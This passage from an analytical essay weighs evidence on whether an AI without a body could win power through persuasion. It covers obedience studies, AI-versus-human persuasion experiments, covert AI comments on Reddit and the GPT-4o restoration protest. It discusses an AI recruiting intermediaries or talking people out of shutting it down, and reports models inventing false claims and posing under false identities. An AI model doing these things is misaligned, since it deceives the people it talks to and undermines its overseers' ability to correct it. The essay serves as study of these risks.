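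Because they changed both things at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the intervening eleven years. But it seems likely that colleagues mattered on the ward, because in Milgram's laboratory, where only the people alongside the participant changed, obedience fell from about 60% to 10% when two fellow volunteers refused. The difference between 21 of 22 and two of 18 is far too large to be chance, and the caller was out of sight in both studies.

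### "This is the police"

From the 1990s until 2004, somebody repeatedly called American restaurants and shops, mostly fast-food outlets, and claimed to be a police officer. He told the manager that an employee was suspected of theft and ordered the manager to search her, usually by making her undress. About 70 such calls are known, to businesses in around 30 states.

The worst known case took place at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, in April 2004. A caller posing as a police officer kept an assistant manager following his instructions for about three hours while an 18-year-old employee was held in a back office. He then gave orders to the assistant manager's fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee. Like Milgram, the caller raised his demands in small steps, and he claimed to have the store's manager on another line. The hoax ended when a maintenance worker refused to take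 part and the assistant manager called her boss, who knew nothing about any police officer. A jury later acquitted the man charged with making the call.

These calls went further than any experimenter could. A caller with a false title got ordinary managers who had never met him to do terrible things. They believed the person they were mistreating was real, because she was standing in front of them. As with fraudulent emails, nobody counted the failures, because managers who hung up had little reason to tell anyone. The success rate therefore depends on how many calls he made, and would be about one in ten for 700 attempts or one in 100 for 7,000.

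### Orders from a robot

An AI could claim to be a doctor or a police officer, but people might also obey it knowing that it is a machine. Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023), in *Obedience to robot*, repeated the shortened version of Milgram's experiment with either a humanoid robot or a professor giving the orders. In each group of 20, 90% obeyed to the end. According to Science in Poland, the two people in each group who refused did so no earlier than the seventh of the ten switches. With groups this small, a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

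The same Polish university, SWPS University, reports another study in which 63% of people obeyed a robot supervising their work, compared with 75% for a human supervisor. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot, which resembles how Milgram's volunteers quietly disobeyed orders given by telephone.

Neither experiment tested an agent without a body. The robot was physically present, and university researchers had visibly put it in charge, much as Milgram's experimenter put the fellow volunteer in charge. People may have been obeying the researchers through the robot. The results suggest that once people have accepted an authority, they aren't much less likely to obey it because it is a machine, but they don't show that a machine could establish such authority by itself.

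### The price of absence

Obedience fell by about 43 percentage points when the experimenter left the room in Milgram's experiment, and by about 12 in Dolinski and Grzyb's. If either figure carried over to other settings, many people would still obey an agent that could only telephone them, and the agent could partly make up for the lower rate of obedience by calling more people.

Borrowed authority can more than make up for the influence lost to distance. Hofling's unknown doctor was obeyed more often by telephone than Milgram's experimenter was in person, although handing over a pill is much easier than shocking a man who is screaming. The doctor's advantage came from the hospital, which had already taught nurses to obey doctors by telephone. This is further evidence against the strong reading of Credit, because the same words from a caller with no title would not have been obeyed. But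 it also shows that a speaker without standing can pretend to be someone who has it for a single order, instead of spending years earning it as Jia Tan did.

One call to the real manager can end the pretence. It works best on people who are alone, in a hurry and used to obeying that kind of authority. Nurses who could ask a colleague nearby were much harder to fool.

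## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Hofling's nurses obeyed an unknown caller because they took him for a doctor, so his experiment is better evidence about the influence of titles than of words. To measure skill with words more directly, researchers can give an AI and a person the same task, hide from the listener which is which, and compare how far each moves the listener's opinion. This kind of study is the most direct test of Skill, the premise that an agent without a body would match human persuaders.

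Until recently, these experiments found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 randomised experiments and found no overall difference, though their "AI" included virtual assistants and robot journalists. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, looked only at large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, they found a negligible average difference of 0.02 standard deviations between AI and human persuaders. But the results varied much more than chance would explain, and in four of the seven studies the AI wrote a single message instead of holding a conversation. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to newer ones.

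### Champions against chatbots

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set up a much harder contest for AI. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted about it by text, and rated it again. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political, to measure how much ratings can change just from answering the same question twice or having a pleasant chat. If agreement rises by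 15 points after a persuasive chat and by two after a neutral one, the estimated effect of persuasion is 13 points.

The AI side consisted of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue by supplying information. On the human side, the researchers went to some trouble to find good persuaders and make them try. The last two columns give percentage points:

| Human persuaders | How they qualified | Pay and preparation | Effect over control | AI's lead |
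|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online workers representative of the UK | £12 an hour, £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, the same prizes, eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
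| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten topics by vote, and their bonus for each conversation depended on how well they did relative to the AI. Even so, the AI shifted people's views about one and a half times as far as the debaters did, and nearly three times as far as the random laypeople. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

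Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's. This evidence is limited, because a typical debater held only about 18 conversations and the method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would produce about 16. The researchers also found no measurable difference in ability among the debaters. Either the debaters were all about equally good, or a 14-minute text chat gives even a world champion little room to stand out.

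The format didn't favour people. Canvassers and debaters usually persuade by speaking, but here they had to type. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, while ordinary speech runs at about 150. The AI produced 294 words in under a second.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

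In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could easily be chance. They were 6.0 points less persuasive than the AI in the same experiment before the coaching and 4.1 points less persuasive after it.

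The researchers then handicapped the AI instead, limiting it to about 55 words a message and making it wait about a minute and a half before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they persuaded people. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

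But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half, while the slowed AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. Each of the debaters' claims may well have been more persuasive than each of the AI's. Participants also found the slowed AI less enjoyable and felt less understood by it, so slowing it changed more than the number of claims.

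It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each one might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last explanation would blur the line between persuasion and manipulation. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, people have about 23 seconds to inspect each one and reply. A listener who reasoned like the judge in "Bayesian Persuasion" would also remember that the speaker had picked only claims that helped one side.

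The idea that information is what persuades people came from an earlier, larger study without human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two techniques that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing" (patient listening and personal stories), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

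When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pressed for more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. A model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

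*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. The study gave seven models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction helped Claude and Grok a little but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 points to 11.0. A model also rated the conversations for ten tactics. Heavy use of sources and numbers had no relation to how far people moved, while suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relation of the ten. These ratings show only correlation, and a chatbot may suggest action mainly to people who are already coming round. Information explains a good deal of the AI's lead over the British debaters, but it is not yet established as a general rule of persuasion.

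If the AI won mostly because it could write faster than people type, its advantage might shrink or disappear on the telephone, where it would have to speak at a speed people can follow. None of these experiments tested speech. Many of the frauds and hoaxes people have carried out remotely used the telephone, but many others, including business email compromise, used text.

### Size, training and personal data

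In the *Science* study, larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in a model's training added about 1.6 points to its effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. If persuasive skill came mainly from general intelligence, we would expect the biggest models to be the best persuaders by a wide margin.

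The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would shift a listener's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to about nine, at least matching the effect of the older version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a frontier model or permission from a company that runs one.

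Personal data made little difference. Giving the AI people's opinions, or training it on details such as their age and party, added 0.4 points on average and never as much as one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the reader, or from conversation. In the much larger *Science* study, however, a conversation moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message from the same model.

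Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points when every factor was set to be as persuasive as possible, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

These results don't fully support either side of the argument about Skill. Cegłowski doubted that greater intelligence would lead to greater persuasiveness, and in these experiments persuasiveness rose only slowly with intelligence. But a developer can make a model persuasive fairly cheaply by training it on records of what has worked.

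### Voters before an election

People may care more about who becomes president than about a policy proposal. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

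Two months before the American election of 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron reports that the first effect was about four times as large as that of television-style adverts in earlier experiments. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opponents by about ten points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the study also found double-figure effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

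Kalla and Broockman likewise found that campaign contact had less effect in general elections than in referendums. By 2024 most Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. A speaker's circumstances, the *c* in *f*(*s*, *c*), still matter a great deal when the speaker is an AI.

The effect in Canada fell by more than half when the researchers barred the chatbot from citing facts and data, according to Science in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, in which case the drop would overstate how much facts matter.

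Their own experiments compared chatbots directly with campaign adverts. Talking to a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a short video of a person making the case raised it by 13.5. Claude models came first, and Grok models last or close to last, on both of the issues they tested. But a conversation of seven turns takes much more of a person's attention than a video of 30 to 60 seconds, so the comparison is between two formats as much as between a machine and a person. (They had planned a second human video, about the minimum wage, but a fault in the survey showed participants a blank page.)

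### From opinions to actions

The argument about an agent without a body depends on what people do, not on the ratings they give on a 100-point scale. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate site and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The AI was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to get a signature.

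Talking with the AI for an average of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation an extra 8p on average from a bonus of between 50p and £4. People could earn the organisation more money through the duller task of clicking a screen up to 100 times, but the AI added only about two clicks, and that effect depended heavily on one of the eight petitions.

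Instructions that changed opinions more did not reliably get more signatures. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies added 23.7. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment.

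Those correlations are very imprecise. With only 15 combinations, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the true figure, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for opinions to predict. Better evidence for the gap is that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

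Election campaigns show the same pattern, which suggests that an AI looking for intermediaries would do best among people who already share its professed aim but haven't yet acted on it. Winning an argument with the person who can shut the AI down might not be enough to stop them from doing so.

The petition study had no human persuaders, but for the fourth experiment in the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with a canvasser, the AI or a neutral chatbot, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give something, and donors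 who had talked to it gave more.

Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on every question about the conversation, including empathy and help planning when and how to give. Such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they don't explain how the AI persuaded people. The donation result counters the suspicion that AI outperforms people only at changing answers on a questionnaire. However, the canvassers were asking for pennies by typing, which is very different from their usual work.

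### What remains months later

In September 2026 the same researchers invited all the participants back. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new £1 gift about four and a half months later.

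The effect of persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month in the American election study. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. About a seventh was actually left, so a small part of the change seems to last, although this comparison is rough because the models and topics differed between the studies. The remainder is also evidence that people were not merely trying to please the researchers, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for most of a year.

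How much the fading matters depends on what the speaker wants. A politician who wins over a voter in January needs them to stay persuaded until November, but a fraudster only needs the victim to believe until the wire transfer goes through. The fraudster can also keep talking to the victim until then, as the people who deceived Shan Hanes presumably did. Repeated conversations might maintain or strengthen the effect, but these experiments weren't designed to test this.

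### Four weeks with a chatbot

Another study by the AI Security Institute did follow repeated contact, though it was about attachment rather than persuasion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials, including one in which people talked to a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions reported a 5.8 percentage point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future.

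Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers also gave participants the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took some of their time. More relationship-seeking versions tended to get more goodbyes after repeated contact, but not after a single conversation. However, the most standoffish versions also got a lot of goodbyes, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions could have been due to chance.

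People came to seek the AI's company more while enjoying it less. In a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the Institute described this pattern as similar to addiction. Moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI produced the strongest attachment.

This bears on the weaker reading of Credit, because attachment might give a chatbot standing. Jia Tan took more than a year to earn the trust of one volunteer, and a chatbot can spend four weeks with thousands of people at once. But nobody in the study asked participants to do anything for the chatbot, so we don't know whether attachment would make them more willing to lend it money or give it access to something.

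### A paid audience with little to lose

All participants in the debater and petition studies had signed up for online research and received about £12 an hour. In the *Science* study, they could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Finding out whether people would give a persuasive AI that much attention without being paid requires evidence from outside the laboratory.

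The participants also had very little to lose. Somebody who signs the wrong petition can forget about it, and the most anyone could give Save the Children was £1. A laboratory technician who might lose her job for processing an unusual order needs to be much surer before she does it, and an AI that triples a gift of pennies may be no better than a canvasser at persuading her. The stakes are too different to extrapolate from these small donations to decisions that put a career at risk.

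Hiding the speaker's identity was the right way to test skill, but it also removed advantages that human persuaders usually have. The debaters were strangers to their listeners, who saw neither their faces nor any titles. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against a doctor writing to a patient or a friend writing to a friend, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the people they recruited. However, AI's persuasiveness does not seem to depend on people trusting it because it is a machine. Waldron describes a related study in which arguments written by AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the arguments came from a human expert.

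Finally, each participant heard only one speaker arguing one side, much as Germans did when they turned on the radio in March 1933, whereas the technician can ask the colleague at the next bench. None of these studies tried the harder test of having an AI and a person argue opposite sides to the same listener, who could call a friend before making a decision that mattered.

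## AI influence outside the laboratory

The people who changed their minds after talking to an AI in the laboratory were paid to listen. Campaigns, lobbyists and intelligence agencies can use much the same models, so if the effect also occurs in ordinary life, some of them should have benefited by now. Karthik Tadepalli, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), looks for such benefits in politics and on social media and finds hardly any. He leaves out other kinds of influence, such as an AI controlling what a platform recommends, because the experiments tested only direct argument.

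### Advertisements in the midterm elections

American campaigns took up AI quickly before the midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) counted at least $19.7 million in the new cycle by 28 May 2026, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted just under $80 million by early September. Spending reached $137 million by mid-October, and Tadepalli puts the final total at $187 million or more.

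These counts are too low because the project relies on press reports, disclaimers and its own watch for deepfakes (videos that show people doing or saying things they never did) to find the ads. Only 27% of the 220 ads it had found by October carried a disclaimer. Still, $187 million is less than 3% of the $7 billion that all advertisers had spent by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

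By Tadepalli's figures, Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI ads, and they lost badly. He argues that if the ads had changed minds, Republicans should have gained late in the campaign and beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also concludes that the ads didn't change votes. James Talarico, who was among the candidates shown in the most deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

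The election results can't support that verdict, because a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in them. Suppose, generously, that every $100 of AI advertising won over one voter. Republicans would have gained about 1.7 million votes for their $168 million, or 1.5% of the roughly 110 million people who vote in a midterm. If all of those voters had switched from the Democrats, the gap between the parties would have moved by about three points. Polls often miss by that much for unrelated reasons, and the president's party nearly always loses ground in midterms. The ads had also been running since at least May, so the October polls already reflected much of any effect they had.

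Democrats campaigned against the ads, which makes the ads' effect harder to judge. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were presenting the ads as the work of a party that doesn't care about the truth. They had a receptive audience, since 95% of likely voters in a survey that Greenwood describes said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something. The ads may have persuaded some voters and angered others, and the election result shows only the net effect. Talarico's victory is also hard to interpret because campaigns make the most attack ads about opponents they are afraid of losing to.

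An AI-made ad is also a poor test of what the experiments measured. The AI's lead over human persuaders in those experiments came from conversation, but someone watching a short video ad can't reply to it, even if software supplied the face, the voice or the background.

A campaign could settle the question by showing the ads to some voters at random and not to others. If about half of them support the candidate, the number of voters needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* is roughly

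*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/*d*².

Detecting an effect of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people in each group, which is a lot for a researcher but not for a Senate campaign. The election results are evidence against an enormous effect, but they provide very little evidence about an effect of one or two points, which is enough to decide a close race.

### One reply in sixty

A few campaigns used AI in ways closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that text with voters using material the campaign has approved. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used a chatbot despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". He said the decision was probably the most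 complicated of his campaign.

Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If that campaign had texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would have replied. If the chatbot had then won over 13 of every 100 who replied, about the rate in a chatbot experiment on immigration policy, the campaign would have gained about 220 supporters, or 0.2% of the people it texted. By comparison, doorstep canvassers in New Haven in 1998 reached 28% of the people on their list.

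Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, gives an even lower figure, with only 73 of 8,000 people willing to chat with an AI about politics. Most people don't want to talk about politics with strangers, so some of this reluctance has nothing to do with AI.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat this as half of the problem. They divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that nearly all research on AI has measured acceptance alone. They tested acceptance themselves in two experiments. In one, about 5,200 people either watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, or chatted with a model that made the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and the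 effects on a wider index of attitudes were still almost equal five weeks later. Another 5,267 people saw a real campaign ad or chatted with a newer model about one of three issues, and the chatbot again had no advantage. (Some later models have done better than ads in similar tests.)

They then used simulations to add the cost of getting people's attention. An AI campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The basic relationship is simple:

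cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person to engage / share of those people who change their minds.

If it costs $6 to get somebody to talk to a chatbot and 13% of those who talk to it change their minds, each persuaded voter costs about $46. At $13 per person, each persuaded voter costs $100, and the chatbot loses its cost advantage over traditional methods. An AI can write for almost nothing, but that saves little when a campaign spends most of its money getting people to read. Chen and colleagues also think traditional methods are much easier to expand. A campaign can always buy more television time, but once it has texted everyone in the state, it has nobody new to contact.

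Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he says, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Good evidence supports his claim about attention. How well his claim about existing views holds depends on the subject, since chatbots won over many opponents of obscure policies but moved likely Trump and Harris voters by only a few points.

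### Do people mind that it is a machine?

People's dislike of AI may make it harder for an AI to get their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they considered highly important. Either a person or a chatbot contacted them, to either inform or persuade them. In both countries, people found contact from a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also said it would make them trust the organisation less and avoid campaigns more in future. Open attempts to persuade them drew similar negative reactions, whether they came from a person or a chatbot.

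The penalty for using AI was not consistent for the sixth outcome, willingness to take part. This outcome is the most relevant to a campaign's reach, so the study is better evidence that AI damages a campaign's reputation than that it drives away people who would otherwise talk. The participants were also judging a conversation they had only imagined.

People may resist an AI in conversation less than they would a person. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

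Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when their chatbot discussed immigration. It changed people's views equally whether it called itself a human or an AI. People are less invested in their views on when to exercise than in their views on immigration, which may explain why the results differ.

Companies that run popular chatbots don't face these obstacles, because people start the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the leading chatbots in March 2025, and they expect the risk to grow as more people use them. The Huxiu commentary also argues that if people get their search results, shopping advice and political information from one AI, even a small effect per conversation would give whoever controls it a great deal of power. A model could have this effect by slanting its answers, without sending any unwanted messages. The midterms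 aren't evidence for or against this, since the campaigns had to contact voters first.

### Operations that nobody noticed

Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert influence operations, in which a government or company posts under false identities. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on operations that had used its models. OpenAI rated five of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for posts that never leave one community on one platform, to 6, for campaigns that provoke a policy response or violence. None of the five scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

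This is good evidence that fluent writing doesn't create an audience by itself, but weaker evidence about the best operations today. The models of early 2024 were much less capable, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches. An operation that attracted real followers and arguments would look more like ordinary users and might be harder to catch.

Tadepalli also mentions the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts that a stock phrase from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but as with a broadcast, the total effect could matter even if the effect on each reader were too small to notice. Whoever ran the accounts might also have been trying to make a position look popular to the few officials who decide on exports,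 which wouldn't require convincing the public.

### Forethought's estimate

In October 2026 the research group Forethought tried to account for both the laboratory evidence and the apparent lack of effects elsewhere. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person), and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that today's systems are between the median human and the median professional.

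That is much lower than the debating results suggest, partly because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, creating common knowledge, inventing ideologies and deceiving people. Linch also gives more weight to a general impression of AI's effects in the world than to contrived experiments, but is moderately uncertain.

In the formula *f*(*s*, *c*), a small outcome could mean that skill (*s*) is low or that circumstances (*c*) are unfavourable, and a general impression can't show which. The chatbot that got one reply in sixty may have been very engaging to the people who answered. But Linch has a reasonable defence, which is that a good salesperson finds their own customers, so getting attention is part of the professional's skill and not just a circumstance. By that definition, an AI is a mediocre persuader if it can't get people to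 talk to it, even if it could win any argument with them.

### The covert trial on Reddit

In an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. People on the forum state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. In some of the comments, the AI tailored its argument to the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from their past posts.

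According to the researchers' draft, the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at the 98th percentile of real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated similar arguments by GPT-4o against human ones, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate what a model can do.

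That inference is doubtful, because the contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the Reddit users reported whether it had changed their minds. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive a message seems is rarely correlated with how persuasive it is.

The AI also posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Each role gave it an authority that a debater in the laboratory experiments didn't have, since people are slow to contradict someone about their own experience. Nobody knows how much of the effect came from these false identities rather than from the arguments.

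The researchers had approval from a university ethics committee, which had advised them to inform participants as far as possible. They said they had read every comment before posting it. They argued that disclosure would have spoiled the study, and that the public needed to know what a malicious actor could do. But nobody on the forum had consented to take part, its rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers' instructions falsely told the model that users had given informed consent. When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

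Linch argues that the r/ChangeMyView trial was more realistic because it was unethical, since anyone using AI to gain power illegitimately would also lie. The lying was realistic, but the audience was unusual because people post on the forum to hear opposing arguments, and the rules require them to reply. So the trial suggests that an AI can persuade unpaid people at least as well as other users can, but it didn't test whether an AI can get their attention.

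### The campaign for GPT-4o

Some AI systems have got people to act without persuading them by argument. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the old model, which flattered them more than GPT-5 did, and they protested loudly enough to surprise some of OpenAI's researchers, according to the If Anyone Builds It site. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

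As far as anyone knows, nobody intended this. OpenAI had trained the model to please people, and the users organised the protest themselves. It is also unclear how much the model's words contributed to the protest. Some people described losing a friend, while others complained that GPT-5 gave short answers or disrupted their work. Customers have also forced a company to restore a product that could not talk to them, as when Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985.

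The case still resembles Hinton's scenario, in which a machine talks to whoever is in charge of unplugging it, except that here the users did the talking. Their protests worked once, but in February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, and the company went ahead. The campaign had stopped growing because nearly all users were using newer models, and OpenAI had controlled the servers throughout.

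### A parade and a party

On 31 October 2024 a large crowd, with estimates ranging from hundreds to thousands, gathered in central Dublin for a Halloween parade that did not exist. A website run from Pakistan had listed the parade with a time, a route and the name of a real performance company, and the listing had spread through search results and social media. The crowd went home after police told them that no parade was coming.

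The site earned money from advertising, and its owner had no reason to want a crowd in Dublin. He apologised and called the listing a mistake. He said that people wrote and published the site's articles with help from AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in saying that a language model caused the gathering. Whoever wrote the listing, it worked without eloquence because it gave people ordinary information about something they already wanted to do. It also provided no way to direct the crowd to another purpose once the police had corrected the mistake.

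AI agents have also organised a real gathering, but less successfully. In 2025 a non-profit project called the AI Village gave several agents their own computers and a shared chat room, and asked them to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The agents wrote an interactive story, chose a park in San Francisco and sent out invitations, and 23 people came on 18 June.

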